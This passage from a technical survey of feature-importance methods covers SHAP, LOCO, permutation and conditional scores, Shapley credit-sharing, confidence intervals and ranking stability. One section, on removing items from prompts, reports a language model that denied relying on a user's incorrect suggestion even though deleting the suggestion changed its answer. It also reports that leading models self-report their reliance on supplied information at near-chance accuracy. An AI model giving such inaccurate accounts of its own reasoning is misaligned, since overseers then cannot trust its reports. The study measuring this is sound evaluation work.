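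The theorem does not apply if the analyst knows that the model is simple. For example, a feature's marginal SHAP score in a linear model shows the direction of its effect unless the feature is exactly at its average. The theorem also does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete, or global scores such as permutation importance. SHAP and Integrated Gradients do have both properties, and the theorem shows what an analyst cannot infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe the result too broadly when they say that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once.

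Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the criticism to more methods. They call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of functions that the model might be than the prediction alone does. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about arbitrary differentiable functions, because a function can have any slope at one point and still do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP is uninformative about arbitrary decision trees. Both become informative under stronger assumptions, such as that the trees are shallow (for SHAP) or that the function's slopes and curvature are small (for gradients). A developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a separate problem, which is that feature rankings are unstable when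 equally good models use correlated features differently.

*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a newsletter article, defends these methods by arguing that showing a method can mislead in some scenario does not show that it does more harm than good. The article also points out that SHAP scores plotted against a feature's values reproduce the curve of an additive model, one that sums separate effects of its features. This is a good answer to the example above, because the plots distinguish the two models. Across the five values, the first model's SHAP scores are −2, −2, 2, 4 and −2, and the second's are −2, 4, 2, −2 and −2. However, a refused applicant who receives only their own scores has no such plot, and the article concedes that interactions between features make the scores harder to interpret.

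Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, studied the common practice of averaging the absolute SHAP scores over the data and dropping features with low averages. They gave an example where this fails. The cases lie on a ring, and one feature has a SHAP score of zero for every case although the output clearly depends on it. This happens because marginal SHAP also runs the model on points off the ring, where the outputs can offset the feature's effect. They then proved that the practice is sound if the analyst first shuffles every column independently and computes the scores on the shuffled rows, because a low average then means that the fixed model's output barely depends on the feature. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* instead proposes new definitions of *v* and argues that the resulting scores are safe to use.

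Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly, which they find can outperform more complex methods. To learn whether changing a feature from 3 to 4 raises the output, an analyst can run the model with that feature set to 4. This takes one prediction, but testing many features changing together may take many more.

### Removing an item from a prompt

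A language model can take inputs of different lengths, so an analyst can delete a document or a user's suggestion from the prompt without putting anything in its place. The analyst then runs the same model again and compares the answers. In Covert and colleagues' framework, the removal is deletion, the behaviour is the model's answer, and the summary is the effect of removing each item on its own.

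Zhou, Sang and colleagues' *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses removal of an item as the reference standard for whether it influenced a language model's answer. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, they generate four new answers without the item. They count the item as influential if the original answer matches the answer the item supports and at most one of the new answers does. They count it as non-influential if the original answer does not match, or if at least three of the new ones do. They discard cases where the original answer and exactly two of the new ones match.

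For example, they asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas* and included a user's incorrect suggestion, J.R. Ewing. The model answered J.R. Ewing. Without the suggestion, it correctly answered Bobby Ewing all four times. The suggestion had changed the answer, yet the model stated that it had not relied on any supplied information.

Such statements are a poor substitute for rerunning. Zhou and colleagues asked 11 leading models to name any supplied information that their answers depended on. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential items, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing would give 0.50. Training on labels from reruns raised one small open model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.49 to 0.86. This moves the computation for reruns into training, but the model's statements are still less reliable than the reruns.

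A single rerun is often enough. Labels based on one answer without the suggestion matched those based on four with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though Zhou and colleagues call this figure optimistic because that answer was itself one of the four. The number of reruns grows with the number of items. At four reruns per item, testing two items takes eight extra generations for every answer, and finding items that matter only in combination takes more.

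The comparison also depends on deciding when two answers match. In one case, the model answered "raindrops" with a suggestion and mostly "rain" without it, and the automatic judge counted this as a change. The test can also make the opposite error and miss an item's influence when the item strengthens the model's support for an answer it would have given anyway. Some items are hard to remove cleanly, because deleting a system prompt, or a tool's output halfway through an agent's work, may change the task itself.

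Rerunning a model leaves its weights unchanged, unlike retraining. The two can still give similar results when items overlap. If two documents in a prompt support the same wrong answer, the model may still give that answer when either one is removed, so neither looks influential. Columns *A* and *B* score zero under LOCO for the same reason, but that model must be retrained before it can switch to the other column, whereas a language model can switch between documents in its prompt without any training. Deleting the suggestion about *Dallas* shows how much this model's answer depended on that suggestion. Measuring how much the answer depends on training text about *Dallas* would require a model trained without that text.

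## Why do the two approaches disagree when inputs are correlated?

In a linear model with independent features, LOCO and mean replacement give each feature the same score, and permutation importance gives twice that score, so all three rank the features in the same order. Correlation lowers the LOCO scores, most of all when two columns are identical, like *A* and *B*, but leaves the other two methods' scores unchanged.

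### Two features with a correlation of 0.9

Let *Y* = *X*₁ + noise, where *X*₁ and *X*₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Suppose training has found the best predictor, which returns *X*₁ and ignores *X*₂. The noise adds the same amount to every expected squared error, so it cancels out of every score.

- **LOCO:** Without *X*₁, the best prediction is 0.9*X*₂. The gap between the two predictions, *X*₁ − 0.9*X*₂, has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so *X*₁ scores 0.19. Removing *X*₂ changes nothing, so *X*₂ scores 0.
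- **Mean replacement:** With *X*₁ set to its average of 0, the model always predicts 0. The error rises by the average of *X*₁², which is 1.
- **Permutation importance:** The shuffled value is unrelated to the original, so the gap between them has variance 1 + 1 = 2.
- **Conditional permutation importance:** The old and new values of *X*₁ both scatter around 0.9*X*₂ with variance 0.19, so the gap between them has variance 0.38.
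- **Population Shapley value:** This uses the best predictor for each subset. Compared with a constant prediction, *X*₁ alone lowers the error by 1, *X*₂ alone by 0.81, and the two together by 1. *X*₁ therefore adds 1 if it comes first and 0.19 if it comes second, an average of 0.595. *X*₂ adds 0.81 or 0, an average of 0.405.

| Score | *X*₁ | *X*₂ | *X*₁ as the correlation approaches 1 | *X*₂ as the correlation approaches 1 |
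|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean replacement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Population Shapley value | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

There is no estimation error anywhere in this table, so more data would not bring the scores together.

When two features have a correlation of 1, many models predict equally well, as with columns *A* and *B*. If a model splits the weight evenly between the features, mean replacement gives each a score of ¼. So the scores of 1 and 0 in the table hold only if training happens to put all the weight on *X*₁.

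Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, show that for linear models in general, mean replacement gives a score of βⱼ²Var(*X*ⱼ), where βⱼ is the feature's coefficient, while retraining counts only the part of that variance that the other features cannot predict. The ratio of the first score to the second therefore depends only on how well the other features predict *X*ⱼ. With two features, it is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that shuffling a feature in a linear model gives 2βⱼ²Var(*X*ⱼ), whatever the correlation.

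Gao and colleagues conclude that mean replacement can greatly overestimate importance, because they define importance as the predictive power lost when a feature is removed. But for an auditor who wants to know how strongly a fixed model responds to *X*₁, the right answer is 1, and 0.19 is far too low.

### Shuffled rows and extrapolation

So far the model has been right everywhere, even for combinations of values that rarely occur. Shuffling produces many such combinations. In the example above, *X*₁ and *X*₂ differ by more than 1.34 in about 0.3% of real rows, but in about 34% of rows after shuffling. In a data set that records sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy creates records of pregnant men. Running a model on such rare or impossible cases is called extrapolation, and critics of interventional scores also object to it.

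*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) separates this problem from the one in the table. How to summarise a known function of correlated features depends on the purpose. But if an analyst uses a trained model's permutation scores to estimate the true function's scores, extrapolation can bias the estimate.

Hooker and colleagues simulated 2,000 observations of ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features with very little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others had 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When all ten were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regressions ranked them in the order of their coefficients. They then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. Linear regressions kept the correct order, but forests and networks ranked the correlated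 pair above the three other features with a coefficient of 1, and often above the feature with 1.2.

A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome depends only on *x*₁, and *x*₂ is correlated with it, so the training rows lie along a diagonal band. A tree divides the plane into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each one. Almost no rows have a high *x*₁ and a low *x*₂, so a rectangle covering that corner must extend to the band. In some trees it includes rows where both features are high, and in others rows where both are low. The forest averages the two kinds of tree, so its prediction in the corner is too low. Shuffling *x*₂ moves many rows into such corners and changes their predictions, so *x*₂ appears important although it has no effect on the outcome.

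This explains the useless feature's score but not why both scores rise when both features matter. Hooker and colleagues attribute that rise to the stronger joint signal that two correlated features carry, which makes the trees split on one or the other more often. Neural networks fail differently, by making erratic predictions away from the band. A hundred networks trained on data of this kind disagreed much more there than near the band, and these erratic predictions also raise the error after shuffling.

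More data helps only partly. In another version of the simulation, the correlated pair had coefficients of 0.8, which should give them an average rank of 4, counting from the least important feature. Larger samples eliminated the excess over 4 when the correlation was low but only reduced it when the correlation was high, where the average rank never fell below 5, even with 5,000 observations.

Bladen and Cutler (2024), in *Assessing agreement between permutation and dropout variable importance methods*, trained a forest on 1,000 rows with 12 features, four of which had correlations of 0.95 with one another, and computed permutation and LOCO scores on separate validation rows. Permutation scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the true coefficients, while LOCO scores had only about 0.7. LOCO scores instead matched the features' *t*-statistics almost perfectly. A *t*-statistic is a coefficient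 divided by its standard error. The standard error grows when other features can predict the feature, so the *t*-statistic shrinks under correlation, just as the LOCO score does.

The two simulations conflict less than they seem to. Hooker and colleagues computed their scores on the training rows or with the forest's built-in method, which tests each tree on the rows it did not train on. Bladen and Cutler found that both options worked less well than using validation data. Bladen and Cutler's task was also easier, because the coefficients were all 0, 2 or 5, and scores could correlate highly with them without distinguishing 1 from 1.2. When they made the outcome depend on the cosines of the features, correlated and independent features with equal coefficients received different scores under every post-hoc version they tried. Using validation data is therefore an easy improvement, but it doesn't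 remove the problem for strongly curved functions.

Extrapolation is not always an error. Hooker and colleagues exclude audits of a fixed model from their criticism, because a random forest's response to *x*₂ is a real property of the model even in regions without training data. Whether that response matters to an auditor depends on whether the model will ever receive inputs from those regions.

### Alternatives that stay close to the data

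Hooker and colleagues tested four importance scores that are computed without running a model far from its training data. Two are LOCO and conditional permutation importance. The third retrains the model after shuffling the feature's column, as the LOFO chapter suggests. The fourth retrains it after replacing the feature's values with ones drawn to fit the other features. On data sets of 200 rows, all four scores ranked the features in nearly the same order for forests, networks and linear regressions, and all four gave less importance to the two correlated features as the correlation between them rose.

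Hooker and colleagues prove that the four scores have the same population value under squared error. *Disentangled Feature Importance* points out a missing factor of ½, since conditional permutation gives twice the LOCO score (0.38 versus 0.19 in the example above). The factor is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect rankings.

None of the four alternatives restores the order of the coefficients, the standard that shuffling failed. In the ten-feature simulation, each feature in the correlated pair keeps only about a fifth of its variance once the other is known, so its population LOCO score is lower than that of the independent feature with half its coefficient. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that their alternatives measure a different quantity. The advantage of these alternatives is that a trained model's score is close to the true function's score. To measure a correlated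 pair's joint contribution, Hooker and colleagues also recommend removing the features as a group.

The choice of score also changes the conclusions on real data. Hooker and colleagues used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under the forest's built-in permutation score but low when they shuffled it and retrained. The public version of this data set also includes a "feels-like" temperature, which may explain why the retrained forest lost little accuracy. An analyst who kept only the features with the highest permutation scores might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which mattered more after retraining.

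Shuffling and retraining can also give misleading results when inputs are correlated. Hooker and colleagues added noise columns that were each correlated at 0.7 with a real feature but carried no further information about the outcome. In a test at the 5% level, such columns should appear important in about 5% of trials. With shuffling and retraining, the rate was much higher in many settings, because shuffling also breaks the columns' links to the real features. Replacement values that preserved those links brought the rate back to about 5%. Hooker and colleagues therefore call the fourth score "essentially the gold standard", but it is the most demanding because it requires both a retrained model and a model of how the features are related.

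### Removing the effect of correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman call the effect of correlation on LOCO "correlation distortion". They want to measure how strongly the best predictor depends on a feature, regardless of how that feature correlates with others. They compare scores for *X*₁ when the outcome is β*X*₁ + γ*X*₂ + … + γ*X*_d + noise and *X*₁ has variance 1. The last column gives the values they report for two corrected versions of LOCO.

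| Coefficients and features | LOCO | Population Shapley value | Normalised or decorrelated LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only *X*₁ matters, independent features | β² | β² | β² |
| Only *X*₁ matters, identical features | 0 | β²/*d* | β² |
| All except *X*₁ matter, independent features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All except *X*₁ matter, identical features | 0 | γ²(*d* − 1)²/*d* | 0 |

Their preprint gives the Shapley value in the last row as γ²*d*², which cannot be right. With ten identical features and γ = 1, the outcome is nine times the shared value plus noise, so the variance to divide among the features is 81. Because the features are identical, each must receive 8.1, but the printed formula gives each 100. The preprint's more general formula also gives 8.1. Their point still holds, because 8.1 is a large score for a feature with a coefficient of zero.

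Normalised LOCO divides the LOCO score by the variance left in the feature once the others are known. In the two-feature example, *X*₁ scores 0.19/0.19 = 1 and *X*₂ scores 0. In any linear model, this score equals the feature's squared coefficient. For identical features, the division is 0/0, so the β² in the table is the limit as the correlation approaches 1, which cannot be estimated from data with identical columns.

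In curved models, normalising can overcorrect. Suppose the outcome is *X*₁² plus noise and the correlation is again 0.9. The LOCO score of *X*₁ is 0.69, much lower than the 2 it would be if the features were independent. Dividing by 0.19 raises it to 3.62, which is much too high.

Decorrelated LOCO, which Verdinelli and Wasserman (2024), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, developed separately, is the score that LOCO would give if the feature were independent of the others. Its formula keeps the best predictor μ and the separate distributions of the feature *W* and the other features *Z*, but pairs their values at random:

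E[(μ(*W*, *Z*) − μ₀(*Z*))²] / Var(*W*),

where μ₀(*Z*) is the average of μ over all values of *W*. For the squared outcome, this gives 2 at any correlation.

The decorrelated score pairs feature values at random, as shuffling does, so the extrapolation problem returns. The formula needs the value of μ at combinations that rarely occur, where a trained model has to extrapolate. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated an outcome of 5*W* plus noise in which another feature was close to 3*W*². Almost all the data lay along a curve, most random pairs fell far from it, and the decorrelated score was much too small. Any score that ignores how the features are correlated has this problem, unless the analyst assumes a form for μ. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction a "Faustian bargain" and recommend normalised LOCO as a compromise.

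Even normalised LOCO needs a suitable model. With 21 correlated features and a linear outcome, ordinary random forests gave scores that were too low, and the error grew with the correlation. Verdinelli and Wasserman corrected this by fitting a linear regression first and training the forest on the residuals.

### Sharing credit among correlated features

Shapley values divide the credit for information that features share. In the two-feature example, *X*₁ and *X*₂ can each supply the same 0.81 of the explained variance, and only *X*₁ supplies the other 0.19. Each feature therefore gets half of the 0.81, and *X*₁ also gets the 0.19.

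Four axioms lead to this division. The scores must add up to the total value, features that contribute equally to every subset must score equally, a feature that adds nothing to any subset must score zero, and the scores for the sum of two value functions must equal the sum of their separate scores. The third axiom does not force *X*₂'s score to zero, because *X*₂ adds something when *X*₁ is absent.

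Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that these rules suit players dividing winnings better than features in a model. They see no reason for importance to add up, especially when features interact. They also question what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean, whereas a LOCO score is a rise in error. They propose that a score should be zero exactly when the best predictor does not depend on the feature, should ignore correlation, and should equal the squared coefficient in a linear model. *X*₂'s score of 0.405 breaks the first of these rules. But their rules assume that a coefficient is the right measure of importance, which they admit is debatable. Shapley's rules similarly assume that there is a total to share.

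Supporters reply that these scores are meant to share credit. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote Iooss and Prieur, who value the scores for dividing the joint contribution of correlated inputs among them. They also quote Williamson and Feng, who object that earlier scores give zero to two interchangeable features that both predict the outcome. This defence is strongest when the features are identical. No data could then establish that *X*₁ has a coefficient of zero, as the criticism assumes, and equal scores are reasonable. The defence is weaker at a correlation of 0.9, where enough data would show that *X*₂ adds nothing to *X*₁.

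Sharing credit among similar columns also makes each column's score depend on how many of them are in the data. If ten identical columns jointly explain a variance of 1, each scores 0.1, and an unrelated feature that explains 0.2 ranks above all of them. An analyst who kept only the top feature would lose most of the available accuracy.

The best score therefore depends on its purpose. LOCO suits a clinic that wants to stop taking one of the two measurements, and a post-hoc score suits an auditor of the existing model. A biologist who wants to know which measurements carry the signal, including the signal they share, would learn more from the Shapley values.

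*Disentangled Feature Importance* is designed for the biologist's question. It converts the features into independent hidden ones, scores those, and passes each score back to the original features according to how strongly they vary with the hidden one. For the two-feature example, a symmetric conversion is

*X*₁ = 0.847*Z*₁ + 0.531*Z*₂ and *X*₂ = 0.531*Z*₁ + 0.847*Z*₂,

where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are independent with variance 1. Since the best predictor is *X*₁, the hidden features score 0.847² = 0.718 and 0.531² = 0.282. Passing these back with the squared weights gives *X*₁ a score of 0.718² + 0.282² = 0.595, and *X*₂ a score of 2 × 0.718 × 0.282 = 0.405. These are exactly the Shapley values, and the method needs neither a retrained model for each feature nor a model of each feature given the others.

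However, the scores depend on the conversion, which is why *Disentangled Feature Importance* presents its method as a family of measures. Its framework also allows a conversion in which the first hidden feature is *X*₂ and the second is the part of *X*₁ that *X*₂ cannot predict. The scores are then 0.69 for *X*₁ and 0.81 for *X*₂, so the feature that the outcome does not depend on ranks first. When two features are identical, the method can give each one all of the explained variance, whereas Shapley values give each one half. A high score under this method doesn't show that a feature is needed, and it means little unless the analyst also reports the conversion.

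## How certain is an importance score?

An importance score computed from data is an estimate, and a second data set would give a different one. In the earlier example, the outcome is *Y* = *X*₁ + noise. *X*₁, *X*₂ and the noise each have variance 1, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ have a correlation of 0.9. The population LOCO scores are 0.19 for *X*₁ and 0 for *X*₂. An analyst who estimates them faces four kinds of error.

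### Where the error in a LOCO score comes from

The first source of uncertainty is the finite test set. The score is an average over test rows, so it changes with the rows used, even if both models are perfect. With 1,000 rows, its standard error (the typical size of this sampling error) is 0.029, so an estimate of 0.19 has a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.25. With 100 rows, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.37.

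The finite training set adds error that more test data cannot remove. In a linear regression trained on *n* rows, each extra coefficient raises the expected squared error by about σ²/*n*, where σ² is the noise variance. The useless *X*₂ adds this error to the full model but not to the reduced model, so its expected LOCO score is about −0.01 with 100 training rows and −0.001 with 1,000.

An imperfect fit causes error that may not shrink with more data at all, as when a linear procedure receives *x* but not *x*².

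Seed noise is the difference between models trained on the same data with different random initialisations or data orders. LOCO compares two separately trained models, so its score includes this noise twice. Suppose the seed alone moves a network's test error by about 0.02. The difference between two networks then moves by about 0.028, which is as much as the uncertainty from using 1,000 test rows in the example. Training five networks with the input and five without, then averaging the errors in each group, reduces this seed noise to about 0.013.

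In *Measuring Variable Importance in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Confidence*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2025) looked for the features that determine how much a person benefits from a treatment, using 25 real characteristics of 747 infants and simulated outcomes. A neural network estimated the benefits more accurately than a random forest adapted to this task. But with the network, LOCO identified the important features less well than with the forest, and its false positive rate exceeded the intended 5%. The researchers attribute both results to random variation in the network's training.

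### A confidence interval, step by step

Cross-fitting aims at the population score and uses every row for both training and testing:

1. Divide the *n* rows at random into blocks, for example five.
2. For each block, train a full and a reduced model on the other four blocks.
3. For each row in the block, subtract the full model's loss from the reduced model's loss.
4. Average the differences over all *n* rows to get the score.
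5. Compute the standard deviation *s* of the differences. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96*s*/√*n*.

With five blocks and 12 features, this takes 65 training runs.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also describe an interval that needs no standard error. The analyst divides the data into six blocks, computes a score in each, and reports the range from the lowest to the highest. If each score is equally likely to be too high or too low, all six fall on the same side of the true value only one time in 32, so the range covers the true value about 97% of the time. The drawback is that each pair of models trains on less than a sixth of the data.

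### Second-order bias

Cross-fitting works only if errors in the models have little effect on the score. For example, suppose *X*₁ is independent of the other features, has variance 1 and a coefficient of 1, and no other feature matters. Its true LOCO score is 1. If a lasso shrinks the coefficient to 0.9, the full model's squared error rises by 0.1² = 0.01, so the score falls to 0.99. A 10% error in the coefficient therefore causes a 1% error in the score.

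The bias is second-order, meaning proportional to the square of the model's error, because the best predictor minimises the expected loss and the loss is almost flat near a minimum. Williamson and colleagues prove that the same reasoning covers a large class of performance measures, so their estimates need no correction for bias.

The property depends on how the analyst computes the score. In their version of the steps above, Verdinelli and Wasserman average the squared gap between the two models' predictions instead of the difference in losses. The two scores have the same population value, but in the lasso example the squared gap is 0.9² = 0.81, an error of 19%. The difference in losses is therefore safer.

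Decorrelated LOCO has the same weakness as the squared gap, but the analyst cannot avoid it by using losses, because the score pairs feature values at random and nobody has observed outcomes for these artificial pairs. Statisticians can often remove such a bias with the influence curve, which describes how strongly each observation affects an estimate. For decorrelated LOCO, this requires estimating how common each pair of values is in the real data. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider that impractical, especially when the features are strongly correlated, which is when the score would be most useful.

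Second-order bias is harmless only if it shrinks faster than the sampling error, which falls as 1/√*n*. The models' typical error must therefore fall faster than 1/*n*^¼. A general method is guaranteed to achieve this only if the true function is smooth enough to have more derivatives than half the number of features. With 12 features, that means more than six. If the function has only two, the guaranteed error at 10,000 rows is of order 0.3. Its square is about 0.1, ten times 1/√*n*, which is 0.01. The interval then covers the estimator's average value, which may be far from the population score.

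### The problem at zero importance

Analysts often want to know whether a feature matters at all, but the usual interval fails for this question. For LOCO, a row's value on the influence curve is its difference in losses minus the average difference. If the feature is useless, the best full and reduced predictors are identical, so the influence curve is zero on every row.

The only variation left comes from errors in the fitted models, and in well-behaved cases it shrinks as 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*. At 10,000 rows, 1/*n* is 0.0001 and 1/√*n* is 0.01. The bias also shrinks as 1/*n*, so it never becomes small compared with the spread. In linear regression with equally large training and test sets, the bias is typically about half the standard error, however much data there is. The factor 1.96 also assumes a normal distribution, which the estimates no longer follow.

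For features that matter slightly, the behaviour is in between. Verdinelli and Wasserman know of no confidence interval that is valid whatever the feature's importance and also shrinks at the faster rate when the importance is zero. They describe three remedies, each of which adds uncertainty of order 1/√*n*.

Williamson and colleagues measure the full model's loss on one part of the data and the reduced model's loss on another. The random errors in the two losses no longer cancel, so the variance stays positive even for a useless feature.

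Dai, Shen and Pan (2021), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, add random noise to each row's difference in losses. They designed the test for groups of features, such as a region of a lung scan that may be related to COVID-19. The analyst sets the whole region to a constant, which keeps the image the same size, and then retrains.

Verdinelli and Wasserman keep the same estimate and widen the confidence interval on each side by the outcome's standard deviation divided by √*n*. This works because, when the true importance is zero, the estimate's error shrinks faster than the added width.

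The table shows the drawback of each remedy in the example with *X*₁ and *X*₂. It assumes perfect models and 1,000 test rows, with 500 for each model in the table's second row. The noise in the table's third row has a standard deviation of 1, chosen for illustration.

| Method | 95% interval for *X*₁ (true score 0.19) | 95% interval for *X*₂ (true score 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | ±0.057 | ±0 |
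| Separate data splits | ±0.193 | ±0.175 |
| Added noise | ±0.084 | ±0.062 |
| Widened interval | ±0.101 | ±0.045 |

With separate splits, the interval for *X*₁ includes zero even though removing *X*₁ raises the squared error by 19%.

Another disadvantage of adding noise is that two analysts with the same data and models can reach different conclusions. Dai and colleagues reduce this instability by repeating the split, usually three to ten times, and combining the p-values. One rule for five splits is to multiply the middle p-value by 5/3, so 0.02 becomes 0.033. They also offer a version that uses separate splits instead of noise. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider the noise unnecessary, but they concede that all three remedies, including their own, are ad hoc.

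*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) reports simulations with a linear outcome and 100 correlated features, about a quarter of which mattered. LOCO with separate splits did worst. It had little power, meaning that it missed many important features. It was also the only procedure whose false-positive rate exceeded the intended 5%, and it needed a large sample to bring that rate down. But widening the intervals can also reduce power. On breast cancer data, the procedures with widened intervals found no important features, even though the added width shrank as 1/*n*.

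A stronger assumption can avoid the trade-off. *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) uses an independence assumption to build a randomisation test that controls false positives at any sample size, without splitting the data or adding noise. This assumption is natural in a randomised experiment but hard to justify for most observational data.

### Double robustness

Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that conditional permutation importance has an advantage over LOCO in recognising useless features.

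Their version creates replacement values by predicting the feature from the others and adding shuffled residuals, the parts that this prediction missed. The score is doubly robust, which means that for a useless feature it approaches zero if either the replacement values are realistic or the model does not use the feature. Swapping in realistic values for a useless feature does not change the average loss, and a model that does not use the feature gives the same output even when the values are unrealistic. LOCO is not doubly robust, because its score for a useless feature is near zero only if the errors of two separately trained models are both small or happen to cancel.

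In a linear model with normally distributed features, the bias of LOCO for a useless feature shrinks as 1/*n*, while the bias of conditional permutation importance shrinks as 1/*n*². Ten times as much training data divides the first by about 10 and the second by about 100. The second shrinks faster because it combines two shrinking quantities, the model's spurious coefficient for the feature and the error in the replacement values.

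The advantage applies only to useless features, and it partly relies on the model learning to ignore them. Reyero Lobo and colleagues support this assumption with tests on many kinds of model, but the linear model that contained 0.36*x*₁ − 0.36*x*₂ had not learned to ignore useless features after 10,000 observations. In that case, the analyst would need realistic replacement values.

For features that matter, the score needs a correction to estimate the same quantity as LOCO. If the analyst averages the model's predictions over *k* replacement values, the score approaches (1 + 1/*k*) times the LOCO score. This factor is 2 with one value, as found earlier, and 1.01 with 100 values. Dividing the score by it removes the bias. Using few values is better for detecting useless features, while using many gives more precise scores for the others.

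Paillard and colleagues found the same pattern for treatment effects. With 50 correlated features and a curved effect, LOCO's variance was sometimes orders of magnitude higher than conditional permutation's, particularly in small samples. When the effect was linear, the two variances were similar, and LOCO's fell faster as the sample grew. The case for conditional permutation is therefore strongest when the outcome is hard to predict and the features are easy to predict from one another, as may happen when one device measures them all.

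To test for zero importance, Reyero Lobo and colleagues compare each test row's loss before and after the replacement using a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether increases outweigh decreases. The differences therefore don't need to be normally distributed. If the replacement values come from exactly the right distribution, the false-positive rate is correct at any sample size. Otherwise, it can exceed the intended rate by at most the distance between the true and estimated distributions. On the breast cancer data, this test identified several features where the widened intervals had found none, and it still controlled the false-positive rate on an artificial useless feature.

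### Semi-knockoffs

The Wilcoxon test above needs separate test data. A model fits its training rows too closely, so replacing even a useless feature's values in those rows tends to raise the loss. If the dataset has only a few hundred rows, setting some aside weakens both the model and the test.

Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, avoid the split by comparing two artificial versions of the feature and never using the real one:

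1. Train any model on all the rows.
2. Predict the feature from the other features, and add shuffled residuals.
3. Predict the feature from the other features and the outcome, and add separately shuffled residuals.
4. Run the trained model on both versions and compare the losses row by row with a Wilcoxon test.

If the feature is useless, knowing the outcome does not help to predict the feature's values, so the two versions have the same distribution and are equally likely to produce the larger loss. If the feature matters, the second version tends to be closer to the real values and to produce smaller losses. Having trained the model on these rows does not favour either version.

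Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that this controls false positives at any sample size, whatever the trained model. A second procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless features among those selected. However, the proofs assume that the analyst knows the feature's true average given the other features, both with and without the outcome. In practice, the analyst has to estimate both averages. For that case, they prove only that the estimated version approaches the version with known averages as the sample grows, and they conjecture that the error rates are still controlled.

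They tested the method on simulated data with 300 rows and 50 features, repeating each experiment 50 times. In a linear setting with boosted trees, LOCO with separate splits again produced too many false positives, and the widened intervals detected few features. Semi-knockoffs detected more features and controlled false positives. Averaging over five shuffles increased the power further. Avoiding the split also raised the model's *R*² from 0.886 to 0.91. The experiments support the conjecture, but the finite-sample guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

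### LOCO and the generalised covariance measure

The zero-importance problem arises because LOCO scores are squares. In a linear model, a coefficient of 0.1 adds to the score only 0.01 times the variance in the feature that the other features don't explain. The generalised covariance measure avoids squaring. To compute it, the analyst predicts the outcome from all features except *j*, predicts feature *j* from those same features, and averages the product of the two sets of residuals. For a useless feature, the average is near zero but the products still vary from row to row, so an ordinary test based on the normal distribution works.

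In *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, Zheng and Raskutti compare LOCO and the covariance measure by dividing each score's standard deviation by its average. They prove that the covariance measure always has the lower ratio in a linear model. For *X*₁ in the running example, LOCO would need about 3.2 times as many rows to match that ratio. This factor is near 1 when there is little noise and approaches 4 when there is a lot.

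Part of this advantage comes from the criterion. If a coefficient is uncertain by 5%, its square is uncertain by about 10%, which alone accounts for a factor of 4 in the variance. Squaring loses only the sign. In classical linear regression, testing the rise in error gives the same p-value as testing the coefficient. The covariance measure's practical advantage is that its interval doesn't need to be widened when the feature is useless.

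The covariance measure can also miss features entirely. If *Y* = *X*² + noise and *X* is symmetric around zero, positive and negative products cancel and the measure is zero, although *X* determines everything predictable about *Y*. LOCO detects such a feature. Zheng and Raskutti's simulations used 1,000 rows and 20 features, eight of which mattered. The covariance measure generally found more of the eight than LOCO in a curved model without interactions, but neither method found many when the features interacted. The covariance measure also requires training 2*p* models for *p* features, compared with *p* + 1 for LOCO.

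They also predicted the prices of 1,863 Airbnb listings in Quebec City from the features that each method selected. With boosted trees, the squared error was 0.251 using the covariance measure's features and 0.296 using LOCO's. But the covariance measure generally selected more features, so its lower error does not show that it was better at rejecting useless ones.

### How stable are post-hoc rankings?

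SHAP scores can change from run to run even when the model and case are fixed, because the usual approximations sample subsets of features at random. More computation reduces this error without new data. Goldwasser and Hooker use the variation among the samples to test whether the top-ranked feature really has the highest score, then whether the second-ranked feature really has the second highest, and so on until a test fails.

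The number of samples needed depends on how close the scores are. For two features, it is roughly

(1.96 / gap)² × (sum of the two variances).

If the scores differ by 0.05 and single samples have a standard deviation of 0.5, each feature needs about 770 samples. Halving the difference quadruples that number.

Goldwasser and Hooker explained a neural network's predictions for 30 cases from each of five data sets, repeating every explanation 50 times. At the 5% significance level, their tests wrongly confirmed a ranking or a top-five set in at most 4% of the runs for any case. But on German credit data, the tests could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants. If a bank reran the same explanation on the same model, an applicant might therefore get a different main reason for being refused.

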